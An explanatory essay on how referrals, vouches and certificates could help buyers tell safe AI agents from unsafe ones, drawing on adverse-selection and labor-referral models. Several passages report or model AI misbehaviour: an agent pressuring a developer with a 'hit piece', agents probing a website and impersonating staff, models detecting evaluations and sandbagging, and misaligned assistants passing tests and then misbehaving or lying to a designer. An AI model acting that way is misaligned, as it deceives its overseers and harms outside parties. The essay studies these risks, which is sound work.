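# Referrals and vouching as ways to choose safe AI agents

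## Why buyers cannot tell safe AI agents from unsafe ones

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as booking travel, writing and running code, answering customers or filling in forms. The buyer, who chooses the agent, may be a person, a firm or another AI agent that passes on part of its own work. The provider, the firm or person offering the agent, usually knows more about it than the buyer does. A buyer can see an agent's price and try out its skills, but usually cannot tell whether it is safe, even after buying it. People who hire doctors or builders have a similar problem, and many rely on a third party, such as a friend who recommends someone or a board that issues licences. Referrals, vouches and certificates for AI agents apply the same idea. Whether they help depends on what the third party knows and what reason it has to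 tell the truth.

### Hidden types and hidden actions

Economists call the hidden property that matters to the buyer a type, and here an agent's type is either safe or unsafe. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies to AI agents the distinction between hidden types and hidden actions, which economists have long drawn for employees and sellers. Before the deal, the buyer cannot observe the agent's type. This can lead to adverse selection, in which good sellers leave the market because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones. After the deal, the agent or its provider takes actions that the buyer cannot observe, and this can lead to moral hazard, meaning careless or dishonest conduct.

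Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) model both problems together in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*. The value of a job depends on the agent's type, how much costly effort it makes, and luck. The client sees only the result, so the contract can tie payment only to that. Their example of moral hazard is AI billed by the token (a unit of text), where a longer answer means a larger bill.

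The two problems need different remedies. Testing an agent before buying it can show whether it is safe, but does not stop the provider from substituting a cheaper model a month later.

### How unsafe agents drive out safe ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of adverse selection, using the example of used cars. Suppose buyers cannot observe a car's quality, which is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should change hands. But at a price p (up to 2), only the owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, which buyers value at three-quarters of p. Since buyers won't pay p for a car they value at less than p, no car sells at any price.

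A simpler version with two types is enough for AI agents. A safe agent is worth 100 to the buyer per contract and costs 60 to supply. An unsafe agent costs only 20 to supply because its provider skips testing and safeguards. It does the same work, but in 1 contract in 100 it causes a loss of 9,000. The expected loss is 90 per contract, so the unsafe agent is worth only 10 to the buyer. Together, the buyer and provider gain 40 from a contract with a safe agent and lose 10 from a contract with an unsafe one.

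If half the agents are safe and buyers cannot tell which, buyers will offer at most 55 for an agent, the average of what a safe one (100) and an unsafe one (10) are worth to them. Safe providers leave because their costs are 60. Buyers then know that only unsafe agents remain and offer at most 10, which does not cover the unsafe providers' costs either. Trade stops, even though half the agents were worth more to buyers than they cost to provide.

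If a share s of agents is safe, a randomly chosen agent is worth 10 + 90s to a buyer. Safe providers stay in the market only if this value is at least 60, so s must be at least 5/9, or about 56%. Above that share the market works, but not well. If 70% of agents are safe, for example, buyers pay up to 73 for any agent, and unsafe providers collect the same price as safe ones for agents worth only 10.

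The collapse depends on safe agents costing more to supply. If they cost 20, as unsafe agents do, their providers would accept a price of 55 and both types would sell. The collapse depends much less on what providers know, because a provider with costs of 60 would reject 55 whether or not it had checked, or could prove, that its agent was safe. This matters for AI because a provider may build on another company's model and know little about its faults.

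A safe provider could try to set itself apart by offering a guarantee, which Akerlof lists among the institutions that counteract the problem, along with brand names, chains and professional licences. Economists would call the guarantee a signal, a costly step that a good provider takes to show its quality. In screening, the buyer instead takes a step to sort good providers from bad ones. In the example, a full guarantee against the 9,000 loss would add nothing to the safe provider's expected costs but 90 to the unsafe provider's, which no unsafe provider could afford. But the guarantee is worth only what the provider can pay. At a price of 60, an unsafe provider earns 40 per contract, so a 1-in-100 risk of paying out deters it only if it has at least 4,000 to lose. A small provider can go out of business instead of paying. To claim on the guarantee, the buyer must also be able to show that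 the agent caused the loss.

The example also assumes that the buyer bears the whole loss, but real losses often fall on someone else. Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI 'agents'* (2026) describes Scott Shambaugh, a software developer who reported that an AI agent had published a "hit piece" to pressure him into accepting its changes to an open-source project. An anonymous person who claimed to own the agent said they had given it only general instructions. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff during another company's alignment evaluation, though they reached no private data. Neither Shambaugh nor Epoch AI had hired the agents. A buyer who bears none of the 9,000 loss values an unsafe agent at the full 100 and has no reason to look for an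 endorsement, unless the law or a contract makes the buyer pay for the loss.

### Why safety is harder to learn than quality

Buyers can judge some goods by looking at them and others by using them. They can mostly judge an AI agent's speed and accuracy by using it. After a few weeks, for example, a firm knows whether its customer-service agent answers well. Safety is harder to judge this way, because in 99 contracts out of 100 an unsafe agent delivers exactly what a safe one would.

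An unsafe agent that fails in 1 of every 100 contracts has a 0.99 to the power n chance of getting through n contracts without a failure, which falls below 5% only when n reaches 299. So a buyer who wants 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 100 needs about 300 trials without a failure, each as long and as varied as a real contract. For failures of 1 in 1,000, the buyer needs about 3,000. If each trial of a safe agent costs 60, the same as supplying a contract, 299 trials cost 17,940. At a gain of 40 per good contract, it takes about 450 good contracts to earn that back. Few buyers will ever sign that many, but a thousand buyers who shared one set of trials easily could between them, which is the plainest economic case for an endorser.

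The arithmetic also assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it will in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a conclusion can depend on this assumption, using a hypothetical company that runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant. The company starts from even odds that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and assumes that a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in 1% of tasks. If none of the 1,000 tests finds insecure code, the odds of misalignment fall below 1 in 20,000.

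An assistant that adapts its behaviour when it recognises a test can write secure code until the tests are over, so its clean record is no evidence that it is safe. It doesn't need to be conscious or malicious to do this. Volkswagen's diesel cars did the same when their software detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. Current AI models could plausibly do it too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which leading models detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately underperformed.

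If the assistant cannot tell tests from real work, it has to misbehave at the same rate in both. Kovařík and colleagues calculate that a misaligned assistant that loses nothing by behaving well does best by misbehaving on about 1 task in 1,000. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing every test, and it introduces about ten vulnerabilities over the next 10,000 tasks. If it passes, a company that started from even odds should be about 73% confident that its assistant is aligned, far short of 19,999 in 20,000. Adding tests barely changes the 37%, because the best rate of misbehaviour falls as the number of tests rises, but it reduces the harm per task from the assistants that pass.

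A product can also change after it has been tested. HP printers accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing, but a later firmware update made them reject those cartridges. An AI agent is even easier to change. Its provider can alter the instructions, tools or underlying model while keeping the same name and price, and the model's developer may be a different company that releases updates on its own schedule. Three hundred problem-free trials of last month's version are therefore weak evidence that the current version is safe.

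### Delegating without knowing the type

Economic theorists have started to ask what a buyer can do on its own in this position, before any endorser comes in.

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a tester deciding whether to deploy an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. Once deployed, the AI takes either a good or a bad action. A misaligned AI gains R from the bad action, loses 1 from the good one, and gets nothing if it is never deployed. If it knows when it is being tested, it always passes, so testing is useless. The tester therefore erases its memory between rounds and makes the tests look just like the real task, so it has to behave well with the same probability in every test and in the real task.

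Suppose the tester deploys an AI only after N good results in a row. A misaligned AI's best strategy is then to behave well with probability N/(N+1) × R/(R+1). When R is 1 and there are ten tests, that probability is about 45%, and the chance of passing all ten is below 1 in 2,000. When R is 99, the AI is far more patient. It behaves well 90% of the time and has about a 35% chance of passing ten tests, though with 300 tests its chance of passing them all falls below 2%. Testing therefore screens out most misaligned AIs and forces those that pass to keep behaving well much of the time.

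Chen and colleagues' misaligned AI dislikes behaving well, which is why more tests help here while the pass rate in the coding example stays near 37%. An AI that doesn't mind behaving well is harder to expose.

The results hold only under certain conditions. If the AI remembers its earlier tests, the tester can still hide the real task by randomizing the number of tests, but only if it can commit to that plan in advance. Without that commitment, the tester does no better than if it relied on its first guess about the AI's type. Tests can work without perfectly resembling real use, as long as no clue appears only in real use. Kovařík and colleagues analyze a case where real tasks often contain such a clue. The misaligned AI behaves well until it sees the clue, so no number of tests will catch it.

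An ordinary buyer can meet hardly any of these conditions. It reaches the agent through the provider's servers, cannot erase the agent's memory, and cannot build a convincing copy of its own business to test in. A specialist with deep access might meet all three.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) asks how much influence to give an AI when nobody can find out whether it is aligned. In one example, a designer knows that a treatment will help 40% of patients and harm the rest. Treating a patient earns 1 if it helps and loses 1 if it harms, and doing nothing earns 0. The designer gives the AI a fact about each patient that splits them into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the fact relates to the need for treatment. Suppose the patients who need treatment are exactly the 40% group. An aligned AI reports this, and the designer earns an average of 0.4 per patient. A misaligned AI reports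 that nobody in the 40% group needs treatment and two-thirds of the 60% group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie is consistent with what the designer already knows. The designer therefore treats the whole 60% group, which harms all of them, and loses an average of 0.6 per patient.

The designer can hedge between full trust and giving the AI nothing by sharing only a fact that singles out a fifth of the patients. The AI can then add or destroy at most 0.2. In this example, full trust is best when the chance of misalignment is below 1/3, the hedge is best between 1/3 and 1/2, and ignoring the AI is best above 1/2. The cut-off at 1/2 comes from the equal stakes of plus and minus 1. In the market example, a buyer who pays 60 gains 40 from a safe agent and loses 50 from an unsafe one, so the cut-off is a 4/9 chance that the agent is unsafe, which is equivalent to a 5/9 share of safe agents.

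Buyers can usefully hedge by restricting what an agent can do. For example, an agent that can draft payments but not send them can cause a much smaller loss. But these restrictions limit a safe agent as much as an unsafe one. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that a capable agent with some misalignment can be worth more than a perfectly aligned one that can do little. A buyer with better information about whether an agent is safe could drop restrictions it does not need.

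### What developers disclose

Buyers could in principle get that information from the developers. The AI Agent Index is the best survey of what developers publish. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found ample information about what agents could do and little about their safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered fewer products in more depth, looking for eight items of safety information on each of 30 prominent general-purpose agents available at the end of 2025.

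A review of 30 AI agents checked eight items of safety information for each and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no public information on third-party testing. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, in which the developer reports a system's tests and risks. Agents sold to businesses had the most missing information, at 66% of items, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Public information covered all eight items for Claude Code, but only one each for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI.

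Developers more often disclosed certificates of data security and similar compliance, and only five agents had none on record. But those certificates cover how a company handles data, and buyers can learn little from them about what its agent will do with a customer's permissions. A named outside firm had run penetration tests, which are simulated break-ins, on HubSpot's Breeze agents, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. Safety reports on the underlying model, where they exist, are not enough either, because much of an agent's behaviour comes from the planning, tools and memory built around the model.

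Someone may have run a test even where a field is empty. Staufer and colleagues recorded public documents, did no testing themselves, and received substantive corrections from only four of the companies. Their figures are also nearly a year old. But they chose well-known products, mostly from large companies, and obscure providers seem unlikely to publish more.

Providers' silence about safety is a little odd in theory. If a provider could prove safety cheaply, the safest would publish the proof, buyers would think worse of everyone else, and the next safest would have to follow, until only the worst kept quiet. This has not happened, which suggests that proof is expensive, that buyers do not believe what developers publish about themselves, or that few buyers choose on safety. An endorser can help with the first two problems, but not with buyers who do not care about safety.

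### How far an endorsement should move a buyer

An endorser is any third party whose word a buyer uses to judge an agent. A referral is an introduction to an agent through someone or something the buyer already knows. For example, a firm might ask a supplier it trusts which agent the supplier uses. A vouch is a statement that an agent can be trusted, made by an endorser who stands to lose money or standing, called the stake, if the statement proves wrong. A certificate is a statement by a specialist body, usually a paid one, that an agent passed a specified examination.

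Zhang and colleagues define reputation as the belief about an agent's type given its history, which can include reviews, test scores and certificates as well as past work. Past work alone builds a reputation for safety very slowly, because a safe agent is only about 1% more likely than an unsafe one to complete a contract cleanly.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the weight that any of these deserves. Let s be the share of safe agents, a the probability that the endorser endorses a safe agent, and b the probability that it endorses an unsafe one. Then, for an endorsed agent,

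odds of safe to unsafe = s/(1 − s) × a/b.

An endorsement multiplies the buyer's starting odds that an agent is safe by a/b, the rate at which the endorser endorses safe agents divided by the rate at which it endorses unsafe ones. Nothing else about the endorser affects the buyer's belief. Trade in the example needs a safe share of at least 5/9, or odds of 5 to 4. If half the agents are safe, the starting odds are 1 to 1, so a/b must be at least 1.25. This requirement is low, equivalent to the evidence from about 23 clean contracts. The required ratio rises quickly as the share of safe agents falls, to 5 when a fifth are safe and to 11.25 when a tenth are.

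The table compares three imaginary endorsers, each facing 50 safe and 50 unsafe agents, to show what the ratio captures and leaves out. The last column gives the total net gain to buyers and providers if each endorsed agent that can sell gets one contract.

| Endorser | Endorses safe agents | Endorses unsafe agents | Ratio | Chance an endorsed agent is safe | Worth to buyer | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
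| Lenient | 100% | 90% | 1.11 | 53% | 57.4 | 0 (no trade) |
| Careful | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% | 77.5 | 1,650 |
| Very strict | 10% | 1% | 10 | 91% | 91.8 | 195 |

The lenient endorser endorses every safe agent, but its endorsement gives buyers almost no information. The very strict endorser is the most believable, but it leaves 45 of the 50 safe agents unendorsed, and buyers will not pay enough for unendorsed agents to keep their providers in business. The careful endorser endorses 15 unsafe agents but still comes closest to the 2,000 that perfect knowledge would yield. Once the ratio is high enough, endorsing more safe agents can matter more than making fewer mistakes.

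So far a and b have been fixed, but in a real market they depend on how hard unsafe providers try to get endorsed and on what the endorser gains by endorsing them. At any price that covers a safe provider's costs, an unsafe provider earns 40 more per contract than a safe one, because its agent costs 40 less to supply. If endorsements were for sale, the unsafe provider could always outbid the safe one.

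## Models of referral through a known good worker or agent

A buyer can learn something about a new agent without paying anyone. If the buyer already has an agent it knows is safe, and safe agents tend to have links to other safe agents, then the new agent's link to the current one is evidence that the new agent is safe. Economists first developed this idea to study hiring, because firms often hire people their employees know.

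### How firms hire through good workers

*Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes* (Montgomery, 1991) built the standard model of hiring by referral. *Seeing Through Color Blindness* (Okafor, 2020) sets out the model's steps and then extends it. The model has two periods, with new workers in each. Half the workers produce one unit of output, and the other half produce nothing. Firms cannot tell them apart before they start work. Each firm employs at most one worker and must fix the wage in advance, so it cannot base pay on output.

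In the first period, every firm hires from the open market and has an even chance of getting a productive worker. After the work is done, the firm knows whether its worker is productive. The worker may know someone who will be looking for a job in the second period. That acquaintance is of the same type as the worker with probability α, which is more than one half. This tendency of linked people to be alike is called homophily. The firm can send the acquaintance a job offer through its worker. The acquaintance then takes the best offer received or goes to the open market. People with no offers also go to the open market.

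A firm with a productive worker expects that worker's acquaintance to be productive with probability α, which is better than it could do on the open market. A firm with an unproductive worker expects a probability of only 1 − α, so it hires from the market instead. Referrals therefore take more productive people than unproductive ones out of the market, and the wage there falls below what an average worker produces. The market does not collapse as Akerlof's used-car market does, because some productive people have no acquaintance who can get them hired and still have to look for work there.

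Referred workers earn different wages. Someone with acquaintances at several firms may get several offers, and no firm knows how many rivals it has. A higher offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves less profit. In equilibrium these effects cancel out, so offers range from the market wage to some maximum.

The model leaves out the referrer's own motives. The present worker simply passes on the offer and gains nothing from it.

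### Who gains and who loses

*Information channels in labor markets* (Casella and Hanaki, 2008) simplifies the model enough to solve it exactly. Each young worker in this version has a link to one older worker, so some older workers have several links and others have none. If α is 0.75, firms hire about 47% of productive young workers through referrals, but only 16% of unproductive ones. The share of productive workers in the open market falls from 50% to 38%. If firms care only about the current period, the market wage also falls, from 0.50 to 0.38. A firm with a productive worker makes an expected profit of 0.23, and a firm with an unproductive worker makes none.

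Productive people without a useful link lose the most, because firms pay them as average members of a depleted pool. Unproductive people who happen to know a productive worker gain. Firms do not keep all their profits from referrals. In Montgomery's model, any firm can enter the market and hope to find a productive worker, so competition pushes the first-period wage above what a worker is expected to produce. Firms pay the extra for a chance at a good referral later. In Casella and Hanaki's solution, the market wage similarly recovers to 0.49 if firms give the next period 90% of the weight of the current one.

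In Casella and Hanaki's model, every worker gets a job with or without referrals, so referrals change who gets the money but not total output. Referrals do affect efficiency in other models. Chandrasekhar, Morten and Peter find that hiring through networks can help each firm and still be inefficient overall, because entrepreneurs set wages too low and rely too much on people they know.

Referrals can create value in the AI market from the previous section. In that market, a safe agent is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 60 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth 10 and costs 20. There was no trade when half the agents were safe. Suppose a buyer knows its present agent is safe, and a link joins agents of the same type with probability 0.75. The linked agent is then worth 10 + 90 × 0.75 = 77.5 to the buyer on average, which is more than a safe provider's cost of 60. Each such contract creates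 an average gain of 27.5 for the buyer and provider together.

Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the model predicts. In *Social Networks, Employee Selection and Labor Market Outcomes*, Hensvik and Skans (2012) used data that matched workers' test scores to their employers and found that existing workers with high aptitude were more likely to have links to new recruits. Economists have also tested the model in the laboratory.

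### Good workers outside the network

Workers without referrals can lose out even when acquaintances are no more alike in ability than strangers. In the model in *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson, 2020), a firm sees how productive a referred worker is before deciding whether to make an offer. Workers it turns down join the pool of open applicants. People who never had a referral are just as good on average as people who did, but they are in the same pool as the rejected workers.

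This effect can be large enough to stop trade in the AI example. Suppose that 60% of agents are safe, that buyers learn the type of any agent referred to them, and that referrals are distributed at random, with an average of one per agent. About 37% of agents get no referral. Buyers take the safe agents among the other 63% and reject the unsafe ones. The rejected agents and those without a referral remain on the market, and only 36% of this combined group is safe. An agent chosen at random from it is worth 42 to a buyer, and safe providers will not sell at that price. If buyers could tell which agents had never had a referral, they would pay up to 64 for one, because 60% of those agents are safe, and those agents could sell.

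Bolte and colleagues therefore suggest that hiring platforms show which applicants have already had a chance through a referral. A registry of AI agents could do the same by recording past rejections, if rejected providers cannot register again under a new name. Unlike a full-time employee, a safe agent that wins referrals could also keep selling on the open market, which would make the problem milder. But a safe agent without referrals may still get few contracts, and so have little chance to build a clean record.

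Referrals can also be concentrated on the same people. Once one firm has found a productive worker through a referral, a second referral raises the worker's pay but does not improve the match, while someone else may go unexamined. Bolte and colleagues show that this makes unequal access to referrals inefficient as well as unfair, and that when people mostly refer members of their own group, one generation's advantage carries over to the next.

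Okafor finds that a smaller group can fall behind even if nobody starts with an advantage. In one example, two employees from a majority group and one from a minority group meet six majority applicants and three minority applicants. Each employee forms ties with two-thirds of the applicants from their own group and one-third from the other. The minority applicants get 4 of the 14 ties, or 29%, although they are a third of the applicants. Using data on friendships among young Americans, Okafor estimates that this effect alone creates a wage gap between black and white workers of at least 3.2% in the case with the largest estimate.

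Real hiring networks also tend to be stronger within groups. *Neighbors and Co-Workers* (Hellerstein, McInerney and Neumark, 2008) compared where US workers lived with where they worked. Neighbours worked at the same establishment more often than random local hiring would produce. The excess was about 10% of the maximum possible for white workers and 22% for Hispanic workers, and the networks were stronger within races than across them. If AI agents mostly refer agents built on the same model, those built on a less common model could face a similar disadvantage, however safe they are.

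### Why certificates do not replace referrals

Casella and Hanaki add an exam to the model, which workers can take to prove their ability if no firm has hired them through a referral. It costs λ (lambda), measured in units of a productive worker's output. A productive worker passes with probability β (beta), which is more than one half, and an unproductive worker passes with probability 1 − β. So β measures the accuracy of the exam, as α measures the accuracy of a link. Firms see who has a certificate for passing, but cannot tell whether the others failed or never took the exam.

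Suppose for now that an exam has β = 0.9 and firms do not use referrals. If only productive workers take the exam, everyone with a certificate is productive and earns 1. The group without certificates consists of the unproductive workers and the tenth of productive workers who failed. About 9% of this group is productive, so its wage is 0.09. An unproductive worker who took the exam would have a 10% chance of raising their wage by 0.91, so they would not take it if it cost more than 0.09. A productive worker has a 90% chance of the same raise and would pay up to 0.82. At any cost between 0.09 and 0.82, only productive workers take the exam.

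A firm with a productive worker may also hire that worker's acquaintance through a referral. If the exam costs 0.40, a productive outsider expects to earn 0.51 after paying for it, and so would accept a referral at that wage. With α = 0.75, the firm expects 0.75 units of output from the acquaintance. A certified worker is sure to be productive but must be paid the full value of 1, so the referral is less certain but more profitable. Firms give up referrals only if the exam costs less than 0.16, so the range of costs that works shrinks from 0.09–0.82 to 0.09–0.16. The range disappears if β is below 2α/(1 + α), which is about 0.86 here.

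Referrals are hard to replace with an exam because the exam has to be expensive enough to keep unproductive workers away but cheap enough to compete with a free link. If the exam and the link are equally accurate (α = β), some firms use referrals whatever the exam costs. A costly certificate can even increase the use of referrals, because certified workers then command such a high wage that firms with unproductive workers start using referrals too. The average quality of referred workers then falls.

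Referrals disappear only within a small range of costs and accuracies, but Casella and Hanaki warn that real cases may still fall within it. They point to Italian graduates, who relied less on personal ties in engineering and medicine than in literature and the social sciences. One possible reason is that exams measure skill better in engineering and medicine.

The same competition arises in the AI example, with half the agents safe. Suppose 90% of safe agents and 10% of unsafe ones pass an exam. If only safe providers apply, buyers will pay 100 for a certified agent. An unsafe provider who applied would then expect to earn 8 per contract (a 10% chance of 80), and a safe provider would expect to earn 36 (a 90% chance of 40), so only safe providers apply if the exam costs between 8 and 36 per contract. If it costs more than 18.5, a safe provider would rather accept a referral at some price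 below 77.5 than pay for the exam, and the buyer gains from offering that price.

AI providers do have one advantage over workers here, because a single exam can cover thousands of contracts. If the exam's cost falls to 1 per contract, unsafe providers will also apply, and the certificate will be only as reliable as the exam. Even so, 90% of certified agents would be safe, and buyers would pay 91 for one. A safe provider could expect about 27 per contract after paying for the exam, compared with at most 17.5 from a referral. A cheap certificate can therefore earn a safe provider more than a referral, but only if the exam is that accurate, which it would not be if unsafe agents behaved well only during tests.

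### When the buyer is not sure about its present agent

In Montgomery's model, firms learn their worker's type after one period. A buyer of AI agents can't learn its current agent's type that quickly, because an unsafe agent causes a loss in only 1 contract in 100. The buyer therefore has to judge a new agent through a current agent it is unsure about.

Let q be the probability that the present agent is safe. If it is, the new agent is safe with probability 0.75, and if it isn't, with probability 0.25. The overall probability that the new agent is safe is

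0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q.

The buyer will pay a safe provider's costs only if this is at least 5/9. So q, the probability that the present agent is safe, must be at least 11/18, or about 61%.

Suppose the buyer starts from even odds that its present agent is safe. A safe agent completes every contract cleanly, and an unsafe one does so with probability 0.99, so each clean contract multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by 1/0.99. The odds reach 1.556 after 44 clean contracts and 1.572 after 45. A referral through the agent is good enough only when the odds are at least 11/7, or about 1.571, so the buyer first needs 45 clean contracts with the agent.

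The number depends heavily on how strong the link is:

| Chance that a link joins the same type | Worth of new agent if present agent is certainly safe | Clean contracts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 59.5 | No number is enough |
| 0.60 | 64 | 125 |
| 0.75 | 77.5 | 45 |
| 0.90 | 91 | 28 |

The new agent's worth rises slowly with more experience. With a link of 0.75, it is about 65 after 100 clean contracts and 75 after 300. A single failure has a much larger effect, because it proves that the present agent is unsafe and lowers the new agent's worth to 32.5.

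The buyer could learn faster by trying the new agent directly, since 23 clean contracts would be enough. But the buyer would lose money on the first of these contracts, because an untried agent is worth less than a safe provider charges. The referral makes sense mainly when the buyer has already completed 45 contracts with its present agent for other reasons.

Referrals also become weaker evidence of safety as a chain gets longer. If a known safe agent refers a second agent, which refers a third, the third is safe with probability 0.625. The probability is 0.5625 for the fourth agent, barely above 5/9, and falls below 5/9 for the fifth. This matters when AI agents pass work on to other agents, because the buyer may know only the first.

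These figures assume that half the agents are safe. Whatever the share, a link of this strength to a known safe agent multiplies the odds that the referred agent is safe by 3, as the careful endorser did in the previous section. So at least about 29% of agents must be safe for a single referral to work, even when the buyer is certain that its present agent is safe.

A buyer with a safe agent may not need a referral, because the same software can often take on more work. A firm, by contrast, has to replace a worker who retires. Referrals become useful when the current agent cannot do a new task, or when its provider withdraws or replaces it.

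### What a link between AI agents could be

People form ties by living, studying or working together. For AI agents, the closest equivalents are probably sharing a developer, a base model (the general AI model on which an agent is built) or an operator (the party that sets up and runs the agent). Each could make two agents alike in a different way.

Agents from the same developer may have gone through similar testing and have similar safeguards. Agents built on the same base model may share its faults, but their instructions, tools and permissions can differ, and these also affect safety. Agents run by the same operator may have the same monitoring and the same limits on what they can do. A careful operator could make a mediocre model fairly safe for a particular job, but even a good model may be unsafe if its operator carelessly gives it access to things it should not have.

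The link must also be difficult for unsafe providers to obtain. Casella and Hanaki stress in their 2005 working paper of the same title that young workers in the model cannot choose to connect only to productive older workers. This restriction, together with homophily, makes a connection informative. A shared base model that anyone can rent does not meet this condition, because an unsafe provider can build on it as easily as a safe one. Sharing a base model with the buyer's safe agent may rule out some faults, but it is weak evidence of how carefully the provider built the rest of the agent. A shared developer or operator is harder to acquire, so it should usually be better evidence about the rest of the agent.

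The 0.75 figure is only an illustration. To measure it, a researcher could test pairs of linked agents and count how often both were safe or both unsafe, compared with unlinked pairs. This would take about 300 clean trials per agent. Results for one kind of link also might not apply to another, or to the next version of the same agents.

If the link between two agents is strong because they have the same base model, a hidden fault in that model could affect both. A buyer that keeps choosing agents through such links may end up with many agents that fail in the same circumstances.

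### Why two endorsements may be worth no more than one

Shared faults also matter when a buyer looks for a second opinion. Suppose half the agents are safe, and two endorsers each endorse 75% of safe agents and 25% of unsafe ones. One endorsement raises the probability that an agent is safe from 0.5 to 0.75.

If the endorsers' mistakes are independent, both endorse a safe agent with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and an unsafe one with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The first probability is nine times the second, so two endorsements raise the odds that the agent is safe to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. The agent's worth to the buyer rises from 77.5 to 91.

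If the second endorser always agrees with the first, both endorse 75% of safe agents and 25% of unsafe ones, the same rates as one endorser alone. The probability that an endorsed agent is safe therefore stays at 0.75, however many such endorsements are added.

Most real cases probably fall between full copying and full independence. If the second endorser copies the first half the time and judges independently the other half, two endorsements give a probability of about 0.81. Even without copying each other, two AI agents might make related mistakes because they run on the same base model, rely on the same test results or read the same reviews.

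A buyer should look for a second endorser whose errors have different causes, even if that endorser is less accurate than the first. An independent endorser that is right only 60% of the time would raise the probability from 0.75 to about 0.82, while a perfect copy of the first would leave it at 0.75.

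## Models of what makes a referrer honest

In Montgomery's model, the referrer only passes on a job offer. Real referrers choose whom to recommend, and they may want to help a friend, keep out a rival or earn a commission. A buyer can rely on them only if they gain more from being honest than from lying.

### Competing recommenders

Saloner (1985), in *Old Boy Networks as Screening Mechanisms*, modelled referrers who compete to place their own applicants with the same employers. Safi (2018), in *Essays on Networks, Social Ties, and Labor Markets*, sets out a version with two referrers. Each uses private information to estimate the chance that each of its applicants is good, then decides which ones to recommend. Employers have a fixed number of jobs. They know from experience how good each referrer's recommended applicants are on average, and they hire from the better group first. Each referrer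 wants to place many of its recommended applicants, but also wants them to turn out well.

Suppose there are three jobs. The first referrer has applicants with a 90%, 70% and 40% chance of being good, and the second has applicants with an 80%, 60% and 30% chance. Employers who knew these chances would hire the applicants at 90%, 80% and 70%. The same three get the jobs if the first referrer recommends its best two and the second recommends only its best one. If the second referrer also recommended its 60% applicant, the average for its recommended applicants would fall from 80% to 70%. Employers would then hire both of the first referrer's applicants, who average 80%, and one of the second's. The second referrer would still place only one person, and that person would be less likely to be good.

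In Saloner's equilibrium, referrers never recommend an applicant they think is worse over one they think is better. Employers see only who has a recommendation, but they hire the same people they would if they had the referrers' private information.

This result carries over poorly to AI agents. In Saloner's model, referrers want good applicants to get the jobs, as employers do, and nobody bribes them. Employers also find out whether each recruit is good. Suppose 90% of the agents one referrer recommends are safe, compared with 60% of another's, and unsafe agents fail in 1 contract in 100. Over 1,000 contracts spread across many agents, the first referrer's agents would cause about one failure and the second's about four. Few buyers sign enough contracts to notice that difference on their own.

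### Standing, friendship and rivalry

Firms often pay employees a fixed fee for a referral, whether or not the recruit does well. *Employee referrals as a screening device* (Ekinci, 2016) explains why employees may still refer carefully. The firm is unsure how able its employee is, and able employees tend to know able applicants. A good referral therefore raises the firm's opinion of the employee, which raises the employee's future pay.

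The firm applies Montgomery's homophily in reverse, using the recruit's ability to judge the employee who referred them. Suppose linked people have a 75% chance of being the same type, able or not, and the firm thinks its employee has an even chance of being able. If the recruit proves able, that chance rises to 75%, and if not, it falls to 25%. But Câmara, Jia and Raffiee (2022) point out in *Reputation, Competition, and Lies in Labor Market Recommendations* that the employee's incentive to refer honestly can disappear once the firm has learned the employee's ability from the employee's own work. If the firm is already 95% sure the employee is able, a good referral raises its confidence to 98% and a bad one lowers it only to 86%.

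Friendship and rivalry can also spoil referrals. In the model in *Essays on personnel economics* (Ekinci, 2012), employees do best by referring close friends, even over abler applicants. They also have a reason to refer weaker applicants if the recruit might compete with them for promotion. In the 2016 model, referrals can still help a firm screen applicants when employees compete for promotion. *Monetary rewards in employee referral programs* (Ekinci, 2022) examines how far fixed fees and bonuses can correct both problems. The 2012 thesis concludes that a bonus tied to the recruit's performance can realign the employee's interests with the firm's. The details of a bonus probably matter, since *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2019) found that larger bonuses at a grocery chain brought more referrals but worse ones.

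Both problems have close equivalents among AI agents. A provider may recommend agents made by a company it partly owns. A provider also has little reason to recommend an agent that could replace its own agent.

A referrer who does not lie outright may still exaggerate. *Job Market Signalling Via Social Ties* (Safi, 2020) models employees who gain an applicant's gratitude by praising them but lose standing if the praise proves inaccurate. As a result, they always rate applicants somewhat above their true opinion. Firms can correct for this until ratings reach the top of the scale. If a referrer adds two points to every score out of ten, for example, a firm can work out that a 7 means 5, but a 10 could mean 8, 9 or 10. Exaggerated ratings can thus identify poor agents but not the best ones. This seriously limits their use for safety, because a buyer may need to tell an agent that fails once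 in 100 contracts from one that fails once in 10,000.

### How much a referrer must have to lose

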